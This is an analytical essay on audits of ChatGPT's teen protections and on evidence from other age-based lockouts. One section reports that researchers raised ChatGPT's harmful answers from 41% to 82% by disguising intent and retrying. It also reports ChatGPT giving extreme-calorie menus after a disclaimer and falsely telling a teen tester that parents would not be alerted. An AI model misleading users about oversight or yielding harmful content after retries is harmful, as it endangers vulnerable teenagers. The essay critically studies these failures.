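A teenager who gives a false birth date gets these protections only if OpenAI's software identifies the account as a minor's. To test this, the institute opened several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and used them as young adolescents might. Over seven days, during and after school hours, testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, on topics such as puberty, school lockers, summer camps and middle-school homework. The software did not move any of the accounts to the teen version.

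*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), written from inside Common Sense Media, describes tests in which the testers eventually said they were 13. One reply discussed how much people vary "at 13," but the account remained an adult one. Figueira and colleagues had found the same gap, but this product has a working age-prediction system.

OpenAI does not regard the result as a failure. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that, according to the company, the system deliberately requires several signals instead of accepting a stated age, and predicting a user's age can take up to two weeks. In the meantime, users get some added protections, though weaker ones than in the teen version. The institute ended its test after one week, so the test does not show that the software would still have missed these accounts after two.

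There are good reasons to wait, since a single statement is easy to fake and an adult who loses the full version has to prove their age to get it back. But the delay is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promises. The company repeats its policy of treating users as minors when information is incomplete on *About our SID activities*, an EU web page from Better Internet for Kids, and an account a few days old would seem to qualify. The launch announcement also says that people who "state their age is between 13 and 17" go into the teen version automatically. OpenAI may have meant an age given at sign-up, but many parents would not read it so narrowly.

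The result also contrasts with the press report that OpenAI's software had at one point identified about 88% of minors. If the software had an 88% chance of identifying each test account, independent of the others, the chance of missing even three in a row would be 0.12³, or about 0.2%. The most likely explanations are that the software needs more than a week, or that the accounts did not resemble a real teenager's. The same team also ran all the accounts in much the same way, so if the software missed one, it would probably miss the others. A longer test could distinguish between these explanations, especially if real teenagers operated the accounts with their parents' consent.

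### Crisis resources before and after the launch

Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the institute's 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The institute gave these prompts to ChatGPT on 13-year-olds' accounts in both periods and tallied what the replies contained.

| Share of replies that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
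| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall in hotline mentions is probably more than chance. If the replies were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of about 1 point to a fall of about 19. The fall in replies with any resource could easily be chance, since its interval runs from an 11-point fall to a 5-point rise. Common Sense Media used this second measure when it complained that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals. That weakness is serious, but it was almost as large before the launch.

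The change also varied widely by subject. Hotline mentions fell from 63% to 3% for depression but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. For suicide and self-harm, they fell from 88% to 77%, while the share of replies with any resource stayed at 88%. The institute's minimum for clear crisis disclosures is 95%.

ChatGPT also gave crisis resources when they were unnecessary. The psychiatrists judged that none of 30 prompts about ADHD needed them, but 27 of the replies included them. A teenager who sees a helpline in every answer about concentrating at school may start to ignore it, much as the doctors in Strom's hospital could tire of alerts.

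One possible reason for the decline is that replies became about half as long, which left less room to list resources. The replies also became harder to read, rising from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level, though shorter answers might suit someone in distress. Before the launch, nearly every reply to the 201 prompts asked the user a question, often to check whether they were safe, but only 13% did afterwards. Clinicians nevertheless judged much of the advice sound, and it was more likely to send the teenager to a trusted adult.

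The comparison cannot establish that ChatGPT for Teens caused any of this. Common Sense Media acknowledges that the underlying model may have changed between July and late September, which would mix the effects of the new model with those of the new settings. Such a change is quite plausible, since OpenAI published its safety tests of GPT-5.6 in August. The institute could have separated these effects by running the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods. If hotline mentions had also fallen by ten points on those accounts, the model would be the likely cause, whereas no change would suggest the teen settings were responsible.

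OpenAI told Fried that its larger-scale data showed more hotline resources for users under 18 during the period. Both findings can be true, because the institute asked fixed questions and counted the share of replies that named a hotline, while OpenAI's figure depends on what real teenagers wrote, and perhaps on how many were using ChatGPT as the school year began. It would be more informative if OpenAI published the share of high-risk conversations in which a hotline appeared, before and after the launch.

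### Parental alerts

The institute tested how much it takes to trigger an alert to a parent by creating more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linking each to a parent's account. Testers posed as four invented teenagers with problems of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and each included explicit disclosures, but no parent's account received an alert.

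OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active. It told the institute that a parent's and a teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) quotes a company representative as saying that OpenAI uses this time to confirm the parent's identity, so that it does not connect a teenager to the wrong adult. The delay applies once, when the accounts are linked. After that, OpenAI says it has committed to sending alerts within an hour.

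Common Sense Media checked its records, found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its conclusion. The strength of the evidence depends on how many accounts had been linked for longer. If each account had the same independent probability *p* of producing an alert, the chance of seeing none on *n* accounts would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 13 accounts, seeing no alerts would rule out any *p* above about 21% at the usual 95% level. If only six had been linked long enough, it would rule out values above 39%, which would still mean the alerts were unreliable. If only two had, it would rule out only values above 78%, and OpenAI's objection would be strong.

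Even if OpenAI is right about the delay, parents could have been misled. The testers had seen each link succeed before they started, and OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help page only after the tests. A parent who linked the accounts because of a frightening evening could reasonably have assumed the alerts were working that night.

Four alerts did arrive during the institute's other tests. Before the launch, the institute sent 990 prompts from a 13-year-old's account over several weeks. These produced two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, 450 prompts from another account produced two more, one about suicide and self-harm and the other about disordered eating. Each arrived within an hour of testing on its subject, and neither gave the time of the conversation.

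The headline figure of two alerts in 450 prompts makes the system look worse than the evidence warrants. Only 251 of those prompts called for a crisis resource, and a parent does not need a separate alert for each one. Better measures would be the share of separate crises that led to an alert and how quickly each alert came.

The institute infers that alerts depend more on an accumulated history of sensitive conversations than on the severity of any one message. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and then mentions suicide for the first time would be poorly protected. But the accounts that produced alerts also differed from the rest in other ways. The institute had used them for weeks, and those that produced alerts after the launch had paid subscriptions, while all the new accounts were free. A fairer test of the explanation would be to give some new accounts several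 weeks of ordinary homework chats before the first disclosure.

An alert can also do harm. One of the invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, and alerting such a father might endanger a real teenager. The test counted every missing alert as a failure, though a careful human counsellor might sometimes have contacted someone else.

### Study Hours

Study Hours are a default restriction that parents could mistake for a hard block. During the hours a parent picks, the teenager's new chats start in Study Mode, which gives hints instead of finished answers. The institute found that one small edit to a message was enough to turn off Study Mode for the rest of the chat, without a settings change or confirmation. ChatGPT then completed every assignment it received.

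Even without that edit, Study Mode often offered to give the solution. During the hours a parent had chosen, 43% of replies on a 13-year-old's account included an option to show the answer. On an unlinked 17-year-old's account in Study Mode, the figure was 90%. Students who ignored the option usually got the step-by-step help that OpenAI had promised.

A separate homework reminder was no better at stopping users from getting answers. With Study Mode off, the reminder appeared in 91% of the institute's 80 tests, but ChatGPT completed the assignment in all of them. Before the launch, ChatGPT had completed about 80% of the assignments, though the model may have changed here too.

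OpenAI told Fried that the exit was intentional and that, after consulting education experts and teenagers, it had chosen a flexible design over a parental lock. On its help page, OpenAI accurately says that Study Hours decide when new chats *start* in Study Mode. The disagreement is therefore largely about what a parent would expect from a feature listed among the parental controls.

The audit can't show whether Study Hours are useful, because that depends on how many real students stay in them, and the audit's testers set out to leave. A student who leaves gets ordinary ChatGPT, which they would have had anyway, so *D* in the threshold rule is close to zero. The direct effect is therefore positive as long as some students stay and learn more as a result. OpenAI could measure this from its records by comparing how often students with Study Hours finish an assignment with hints and how often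 they switch to the answer.

The main danger is that a parent may take Study Hours for a lock and stop checking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that with occasional checks from a parent, a teenager works through 50 of 100 assignments without asking for the answer. Study Hours raise this to 60 with continued checks, but if the checks stop, the number might fall to 40. The teenager would then learn less than before, even though the default still helped on some evenings. The logs would show only the assignments done in Study Mode, so the company would not see that supervision had stopped.

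Quiet Hours are closer to a real lock, because the app shuts for the period the parent chose and nothing in the chat can reopen it. However, the institute found that changing a setting on the teenager's device could lift the restriction, because the product relied on the device's clock. OpenAI could fix this by keeping the schedule on its own servers. Study Hours would need a different design, because they include an exit on purpose.

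### Answers obtained after retries

The Centre for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested the same safeguards for its report *Safety Not Found*. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that researchers used four accounts registered to 13-year-olds in the UK, Ireland, the United States and Canada. They sent 120 initial prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and illegal drugs, and classified 41% of the answers as harmful. When they disguised their intent and retried the prompts that had received harmless answers, the harmful share rose to 82%.

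About 49 of the 120 prompts produced a harmful answer on the first try, and retrying the other 71 produced about 49 more. The researchers retried only the prompts on which the safeguards had worked and kept every earlier failure in the count, so retrying could not lower the percentage.

The final figure also depends on the researchers' persistence. If a share *p* of first attempts succeed, and each retry has an independent chance *r* of succeeding, the share of prompts that eventually produce a harmful answer after *k* retries is

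1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)ᵏ.

With *p* at 41% and a hypothetical *r* of 30%, the result is 59% after one retry, 80% after three and 98% after ten, although the chatbot is equally safe in all three cases. A headline that gives only the 98% figure combines the product's weakness with the number of times the testers retried.

The 41% figure is the share of answers that were harmful when researchers wrote prompts to probe dangerous subjects. It does not measure how often teenagers receive harmful answers in ordinary use, since most of their messages are about other things. Estimating that rate would also require data on how often teenagers ask about dangerous subjects and how they word their questions.

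The 82% figure is still useful as a measure of workarounds. A teenager who badly wants instructions for self-harm will probably not give up after one refusal, and the test suggests that a persistent, skilled user can defeat the safeguards most of the time. Teenagers may be less skilled than professional testers, though they can share methods. Reporting how many attempts each answer took would help, because a safeguard that holds for twenty attempts gives a person in crisis more time to calm down or contact someone than one that fails on the second.

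Common Sense Media, testing in the same season, found that ChatGPT generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) got different results partly because of how it defined harm. It counted an answer as harmful if it contained information that could enable dangerous behaviour, even alongside warnings or crisis resources, or if it presented the behaviour as normal or positive. In one case, ChatGPT said that it could not write menus for extreme calorie limits and then gave hypothetical examples of them. CCDH's rule reasonably counts this as harmful, because a teenager could ignore the disclaimer and use the menus. But the rule also puts a factual answer with a strong warning in the same category as open encouragement.

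The new figure of 41% does not establish progress since the Center for Countering Digital Hate's earlier report, *Fake friend* (2025). *Fake friend* used three 13-year-old personas and a fixed list of 20 prompts. Researchers also repeated the questions on a larger scale and classified more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. OpenAI said at the time that its work was ongoing. The lower figure could come from the change in methods as easily as from better safeguards.

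CCDH's test adds independent evidence about parental alerts. The researchers linked each teenager's account to an adult's in the same country. The Irish parent received two alerts and the British parent one, while the American and Canadian parents received none. All three alerts concerned suicide and self-harm, and none concerned eating disorders or drugs. Because the test used only one account per country, the differences between countries could be due to chance. But two groups using different accounts and prompts both found that alerts were rare.

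### False confidence among parents

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media argues that parents will take the announcement to mean that ChatGPT will tell them if their child is in trouble, won't act like the child's friend and won't simply do the child's homework. Torney says in Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (2026) that the new version behaves much like the old one, "and that's not going to be apparent to a parent". In a November 2026 lawsuit, Oregon alleged that OpenAI had misled parents about ChatGPT's safety, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). CCDH says its earlier research is helping the state's case.

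Parents who receive no alert will naturally be reassured, but how reassured they should be depends on the system's sensitivity. Suppose that 2% of teenagers with linked accounts discuss a crisis with ChatGPT in a given month, and that false alerts are negligible. If the system detects 80% of these teenagers, a teenager whose parent received no alert has about a 0.4% chance of being in that group. If it detects only 20%, the chance is 1.6%, not far below the original 2%. A parent who assumes the system detects 80% when it detects only 20% therefore underestimates the risk fourfold.

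A chatbot can also mislead teenagers about whether their parents will be alerted. On an account linked to a parent, ChatGPT told a tester that it would not contact the parents, although alerts were turned on. A teenager who believed this might disclose more than they otherwise would, and an alert would then feel like a betrayal. The experience could also teach them to keep the next crisis to themselves.

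The number of families at risk of false confidence is unclear. Alerts work only if a parent and teenager have linked their accounts, and the teenager must agree to the link and can end it at any time. Common Sense Media warned in 2025 that the controls help only parents who know about them and take the time to set them up. On the day of the launch, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how many families had linked accounts and how often alerts failed. The controls cannot falsely reassure parents who have never heard of them, but those parents' children get less protection.

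The gap between the announcement and the audit results makes it reasonable to infer that parents have false confidence in the restrictions, but the audits tested only ChatGPT and did not measure parents' beliefs. Researchers could measure this confidence by asking parents with linked accounts what they think each feature does and whether they have supervised their teenagers less since turning it on.

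OpenAI could meanwhile easily remove some of the confusion by showing on the parent's screen whether alerts are active yet and that a teenager can leave Study Mode during Study Hours. Common Sense Media also wants users to be able to confirm whether the teen protections are on. That would help most with an account registered under a false adult age, because parents currently can't tell from a reply suited to a 13-year-old whether the account has those protections.

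## Before-and-after studies of lockouts required by law

When a law imposes a lockout on everyone, researchers can compare totals such as seat belt use, playing time or deaths before and after it. These totals include people who evaded the lockout or switched to something it did not cover, so they can show how a whole population reacts, which audits of a few test accounts can't.

The weakness of such a comparison is that other things change at the same time. If belt use rises after a law, a publicity campaign may be partly responsible. Researchers can reduce this problem by finding a similar group that the law did not affect. If the affected group goes from *A*₀ to *A*₁ and the comparison group from *C*₀ to *C*₁, the estimated effect is

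(*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀).

A difference-in-differences comparison removes any influence that shifted both groups equally, but not influences that shifted only one group. The date of the second measurement also matters, because people may find more workarounds over time, or companies may get better at enforcing the rule.

### The seat belt interlock of 1974

In August 1973, NHTSA began requiring an ignition interlock on all cars of the 1974 model year. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), the engine would start only if the driver was seated and had either latched the belts or pulled them out more than four inches. Sensors checked the seat and the belt directly, so the trigger involved little guesswork. But the interlock also stopped people who only wanted to let the engine idle or move the car slowly.

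NHTSA had first tried the system in rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 56% of trips with the interlock, about 50% with only a buzzer and light, and 23% with neither. The difference between the first two rates was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car. Few people would bother to do that in a rental, so the test missed the most important workaround.

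The interlock initially did much better on ordinary roads. The Transportation Research Board describes a 1975 study by Leon Robertson, who measured belt use at 138 sites. In 1974 cars, 59% of drivers wore a belt, compared with 28% in 1973 cars, which had only a buzzer and light.

For *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1976), observers stood at intersections in 19 US cities and recorded whether drivers and front passengers in stopped cars wore a lap belt, with or without the shoulder belt.

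| Wearing a belt | February 1974 | June 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 cars | 76% | 43% |
| 1973 cars | 27% | 20% |
| Difference | 49 points | 23 points |

The 1974 cars lost just over half of their advantage in 17 months. The interlock did not account for all of the remaining 23 points, because the 1974 cars also had a combined lap and shoulder belt. A study that stopped in February 1974 would have found much greater success than one that began in June 1975.

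Telephone interviews with 3,153 owners and drivers of 1975 cars help explain the decline. Congress had ended the requirement early in that model year, so people had bought otherwise similar cars with different systems.

| System when the car was delivered | Said they wore a belt | Had no working system when interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | 50% | 36% |
| Light and buzzer until the belt was fastened | 70% | 20% |
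| Light and buzzer for 4 to 8 seconds | 33% | 4% |
| None | 24% | |

A further 12% of the people whose cars came with an interlock said they tricked it, for example by buckling the belt behind their back. The persistent buzzer did better than the interlock, even though drivers could ignore it and drive away. Fewer people removed it, so more drivers still got the reminder. The cars went on sale at different times, so this comparison is not a trial, and only 326 of the people interviewed had bought a car with the persistent buzzer. Still, people's accounts of their belt use closely matched what the observers had seen.

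A workaround can also leave someone worse off than a milder measure would have. Owners who had the interlock removed often lost the buzzer and light as well, so a driver who would have responded to a buzzer had no reminder at all. If the alternative to the lockout is a reminder, this loss counts toward *D*, the extra harm from a workaround.

Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported that members of the House, impressed by the volume and vehemence of letters from voters, voted 339 to 49 to end the interlock requirement. The resulting law barred NHTSA from requiring either an interlock or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. The backlash therefore also removed the persistent buzzer, which might have kept most of the benefit. NHTSA instead required a light and buzzer lasting four to eight seconds. In a test with rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1% of drivers with this reminder wore both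 belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder. Robertson's *Automobile Seat Belt Use After the Interlock* (1976) called the gains in belt use in 1974–76 cars extremely modest compared with what air bags and compulsory belt laws could achieve.

Automotive Fleet's *Study finds gearshift interlocks bolster seat belt use* reports that a 2012 law let carmakers offer interlocks again, almost forty years later, and that General Motors then sold one that keeps the car in Park until the people in front buckle up. IIHS lent people cars with either this kind of interlock or a reminder and recorded their belt use without telling them. According to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, the belted share of travel rose from 85% to 89% with the interlock and fell from 77% to 69% with the reminder, a difference in differences of 12 points. Like NHTSA's rental study,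 this test could not detect disconnections, because people had the cars only briefly and did not own them.

### Alcohol interlocks

*Drink Driving as the Commonest Drug Driving* describes another ignition lockout, which courts and licensing authorities use for people convicted of drink-driving. The driver blows into a device that estimates their blood alcohol, and the car starts only if the level is below a set limit. The driver must also give further samples when prompted during the journey, with a fixed time to stop somewhere safe and provide each one. The device can also store the results.

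*Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* cites two meta-analyses that both found repeat offences fall by about 64% while an interlock is installed. All but one of the evaluations the paper reviews found that the benefit ends when the interlock is removed. An older review, *Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers*, reports a reduction of 50% to 90% and says that the risk afterwards returns to that of offenders who never had an interlock.

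The alcohol interlock measures the danger much more directly than most lockouts do. Alcohol in the breath is strong evidence of alcohol in the blood, whereas speed is only weak evidence that a person is driving. The interlock still relies on the driver being the one who blows, so a sober friend could start the car for someone drunk, though the later samples make this harder unless the friend comes along.

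The other difference from the belt interlock is supervision. A car owner in 1974 could have the belt interlock disconnected without consequences, whereas an offender who disconnects a court-ordered device risks a penalty such as jail. Courts could also use the device's stored results to decide who should keep it longer, because offenders whom it often prevents from starting the car are more likely to reoffend after it is removed.

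These strengths matter only for offenders who install the device. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks* reports that only 10% to 20% of offenders generally choose an interlock over a short licence suspension, and the older review concludes that most apparently prefer to drive while suspended. If 20% of offenders install one and their repeat offences fall by 64%, repeat offences across the whole group fall by about 13%. Even this figure assumes that those who install one would otherwise have reoffended as often as the rest. More offenders accept an interlock when the alternative is harsher, such as electronically monitored house arrest.

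Studies that compare US states try to measure the effect of interlock laws on the whole population. *Motor Vehicle Safety* describes an analysis by Kaufman and colleagues that used data from 2004 to 2013. It linked laws requiring interlocks for all convicted drink-drivers to 15% fewer alcohol-related deaths, or 0.8 fewer per 100,000 people (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.5). A later analysis of data from 2001 to 2019 linked such laws to 26% fewer drivers over the legal limit in fatal crashes, and laws covering only repeat offenders to 9% fewer.

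The 15% fall is surprisingly large, because with a 20% installation rate the devices themselves could have prevented at most about 13% of the deaths, and only if people with earlier convictions had caused all of them. The states with these laws may have had much higher installation rates, or the prospect of an interlock may have deterred people who had never been convicted. They may also have adopted other measures against drink-driving. The true fall could also have been much smaller than 15%, since the interval runs from almost no effect to nearly twice the estimate.

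### Gaming curfews and playtime limits

An interlock applies to one car, but a teenager can move between many games and accounts. From 2011 to 2021, South Korea barred online game companies from serving players under 16 between midnight and early morning. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, cite an analysis suggesting that these restrictions did not reduce playing time. They caution that the analysis relied on players' self-reports, which can be inaccurate.

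A study in Nature Human Behaviour used records of play in China. From November 2019, the Chinese government required online game companies to limit players under 18 to 1.5 hours a day, or three on public holidays, and to shut them out between 10 pm and 8 am. Companies had to establish each player's identity and age.

Zendle and colleagues obtained records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games and track play. The data covered seven billion hours of play on about 2.4 billion player profiles, from 11 weeks before the rule to 11 weeks after. The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week. The share of weekly profiles with heavy play rose from 0.77% to 0.88%, an odds ratio of 1.14. Before obtaining the data, the researchers had decided that only an odds ratio of at least 2 would matter in practice, so they do not interpret the rise as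 evidence that the rule backfired. Heavy play rose by more in several countries without such a rule, including Belgium, Poland and Sweden.

They also found no fall after September 2021, when China tightened the limit to one hour in the evening on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Average weekly play rose from 1.29 to 1.51 hours per account. The number of new accounts did not rise after the 2019 rule, so there was no sign that minors were opening extra ones. Minors could still have borrowed adults' accounts, which would not add new ones.

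The study's main weakness is that its data do not include players' ages. Tencent, China's largest games company, said minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If minors had the same share of playing time in the studied games before the 2019 rule, halving their play would have reduced the total by only about 3%. Average play rose by 7%, so an ordinary change in adults' play could have hidden a large effect on minors.

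The threshold for practical importance has the same problem. To halve the odds of heavy play, the rule would have had to stop about half of all heavy players. If minors made up less than half of them, even perfect enforcement could not have met that threshold. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that heavy play fell among minors, but still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. Their data support the weaker conclusion that the rule did not noticeably reduce heavy play among players as a whole.

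The games in the data may also differ from the ones the government could most easily police. Unity's customers include many small studios, whereas Tencent has the resources to check ages and has reported complying. Minors could have shifted their play from Tencent's games to those of small companies that ignored the rule.

### Searches after age-verification laws

Researchers have measured this kind of displacement more directly for pornography. Beginning with Louisiana in January 2023, more than 20 US states passed laws that require websites with substantial adult content to verify visitors' ages. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) uses Google Trends data on how popular a search term is in each place and week. It compares searches in each state with those in a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other states chosen to resemble it before the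 law. If the two diverge after the law, the law is a likely cause.

An earlier version of the study, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, covered 18 states. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that complied had fallen by 51%, while searches for the main site that did not comply had risen by 48.1%. Reason, a libertarian magazine, identifies these sites as Pornhub and XVideos and reports that the researchers also found more searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another state.

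The two percentages have different bases, so they do not cancel out. If a state had 100 searches for the compliant site and 50 for the other, the first would lose 51 and the second would gain 24, so just under half of the lost searches would have moved across. If the second site had only 20 searches, it would gain about 10, or a fifth of the loss. People may also have moved to smaller sites or used a VPN to reach the compliant one.

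The economist Ford found a similar pattern in a study for the Phoenix Center, a US policy research organisation. Searches for "VPN" jumped by 47% in the week a law took effect and stayed high for about 20 weeks. The later fall in searches does not necessarily mean that people stopped using VPNs, since someone who has installed one has no reason to search for it again. Ford also found that searches for "free porn" rose and showed no sign of declining.

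Google Trends does not separate minors from adults, and most people in any state are adults. An adult who does not want to show an identity document to a pornography site may use a VPN, while a 13-year-old may give up. These studies therefore show displacement across the population, but they do not show how many minors the laws protected. Ford argues that minors are especially adept at using VPNs, and that the laws would have to deter minors at more than 25 times the rate of adults to be justified. That figure assumes that an adult's lost access weighs as much as the harm prevented to a minor (*B* equals *C* in the threshold rule). A larger *B* would lower the required ratio.

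### Australia's minimum age for social media

Australia has much better data on children themselves. Since 10 December 2025, its law has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalty for breaking the age limit. The regulator, eSafety, considered ten platforms to be covered by the law, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.

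Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, according to the first official figure, and more than 300,000 others by early March. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) explains that these figures count accounts rather than people. One child may have had accounts on several platforms, some of them unused.

A survey reported in eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives a less favourable picture. Researchers questioned 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before or around the start of the restrictions and again in March and April 2026. Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the study.

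| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging platforms at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Played online games daily | 26.4% | 29.0% |

About 13% of all the children had lost their last account on a restricted platform by the second survey, while 37% had one in both surveys. Most of those who no longer had an account still used a restricted platform without one, which is possible on YouTube, for example. Only 3% of all the children went from having an account to using no restricted platform. The law covers accounts rather than viewing, so use without an account does not break it, but such use limits how much the lockout can change children's lives.

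The survey had no comparison group because the law applied to the whole country at once. The children were several months older when surveyed the second time, and older children are normally more likely to have accounts, so the law may have reduced account ownership by more than the 10-point fall suggests. The two surveys also took place at different times of year. Messaging and gaming might have increased without the law, and eSafety describes the changes only as early signs that children were redistributing their time online.

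Children had little need for sophisticated workarounds. Half of those who still had an account said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37% had an account that listed their age as 16 or over. While 18% said a platform's age check had got their age wrong, only 7% mentioned a VPN. This is consistent with the rise in VPN searches in the United States, because few people look for a way round a check they have not encountered. If the platforms become stricter, more children may turn to VPNs.

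Some platforms made the override too easy. eSafety found messages encouraging users to attempt an age check even if they had already said they were under 16. Some platforms also let children repeat the same check until they passed. Each retry gives a child another chance to be wrongly judged old enough, so platforms could reduce the problem by limiting attempts.

The survey did not find the improvements in wellbeing that the law's supporters hope for. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing or offline activities, and 65% thought the restrictions had not affected them. eSafety argues that it is too early to judge the policy because platforms had not yet introduced the necessary age checks. That is reasonable, because most children had not encountered the lockout, so it is unlikely to have changed their health. The removal of accounts does not by itself show that wellbeing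 improved.

Among parents whose children said they had used social media in the past four weeks, the share who did not know about it rose from 23% to 33%. Some children may have begun to hide their use, or parents may have assumed that the law had ended it. Either way, this is a possible harm, because parents can't help with what happens online if they don't know their child is there. Parents' lack of awareness also makes their reports less reliable. In a separate eSafety survey of 898 parents, the share who said their child had an account fell from 49.7% to 31.3%, a much larger fall than children reported. That survey also included younger children and asked parents to recall the earlier period, so lack of awareness may explain only part of the gap.

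A commercial survey reported in AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) found in June that 78% of under-16s still used social media. Only 31% had ever done a face scan, and nearly half of those said they had passed as over 16.

Enforcement has since increased, at least at Meta. Meta (2026) reported removing access to more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts by 30 June. By early December the total had reached 1,536,000, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). Meta now uses AI to look in posts and profiles for clues such as birthday celebrations and school grades, and has made it easier for parents to report accounts. Since November it has also used an age range that Apple can pass on from a child's phone. The number of removals does not measure how many children remain on the platforms.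 It could have doubled because Meta became better at finding children, because many children opened new accounts after losing old ones, or both.

The official survey's results for this later period are not yet available. *Under pressure from Australia, Meta says it has removed 1.5 million under-16* (Smalley, 2026) reported on 7 December that eSafety was still investigating Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat. Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, said there were "still far too many kids on social media".

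Much less is known about adults and older teenagers whom the platforms have wrongly blocked. Before the law took effect, Meta warned of a "significant" margin of error and expected to misidentify some people who were legally allowed to have accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Warns of Compliance Errors as Australian Under-16 Ban Nears* (2025). Meta's later reports do not include the number of such people it removed. They count all the accounts Meta judged to belong to children, so the total includes its mistakes. If 1% of the removals were wrong, about 15,000 accounts would have belonged to people aged 16 or over, and if 10% were wrong, about 150,000. Without the number of wrongful removals, nobody can calculate whether stricter enforcement does more good than harm. The platforms could at least publish how many people appealed and how many won, though a count of successful appeals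 would miss people who gave up and include some children who fooled the check.

### Laws that treat minors differently on chatbots

Australia's list of restricted platforms does not include AI chatbots, so children could have turned to them instead. eSafety found no significant change in how often children used chatbots, assistants or AI companions during the first three months of the ban. However, most children with accounts on the restricted platforms had kept them, so this result is weak evidence of what a stricter ban would do.

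Some laws now cover chatbots directly. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. Its duties towards minors apply only once the operator knows that a user is a minor. The operator must then disclose that the chatbot is an AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Only the last of these duties requires a lockout. Operators must also have a procedure for suicidal users of any age, including referral to crisis services.

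The word "knows" makes the trigger narrow. The bill does not require companies to check ages, so they have an incentive not to learn them, much as they do under the US law on children's online privacy. Another California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, could weaken that incentive. As signed in October 2025, it requires operating systems to pass a user's age range to apps from January 2027, and treats a developer who receives this signal as knowing the user's age. Australia's industry codes, which took effect in March 2026, are more demanding. They require companies whose companion chatbots can produce sexual or self-harm material to keep it from minors, and to check ages where the risk is high.

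No published before-and-after study appears to have measured whether these laws make minors safer. Starting in July 2027, companies covered by Senate Bill 243 must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That figure could rise because more users are in crisis, because detectors miss fewer of them, or because false alarms have increased. It will not show what happened to users after a referral.

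A simple comparison of 2025 with 2026 would also be hard to interpret. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors five weeks before the California law took effect, and OpenAI introduced age prediction less than three weeks afterward. Both companies made these changes well beyond California, so teenagers in other states would make a poor comparison group.

A better comparison is between people a few months short of 18 and people who have just turned 18. The two groups are much alike, but only the younger one should face the restrictions. Researchers could survey both about distress, sleep and their use of other chatbots, and look for a sudden change at the eighteenth birthday. They would need to ask about borrowed accounts and false ages, because a company's records would put many of those users in the wrong age group. They would also have to allow for other things that change at 18, such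 as leaving school, perhaps by checking whether the same sudden change existed before the restrictions began.
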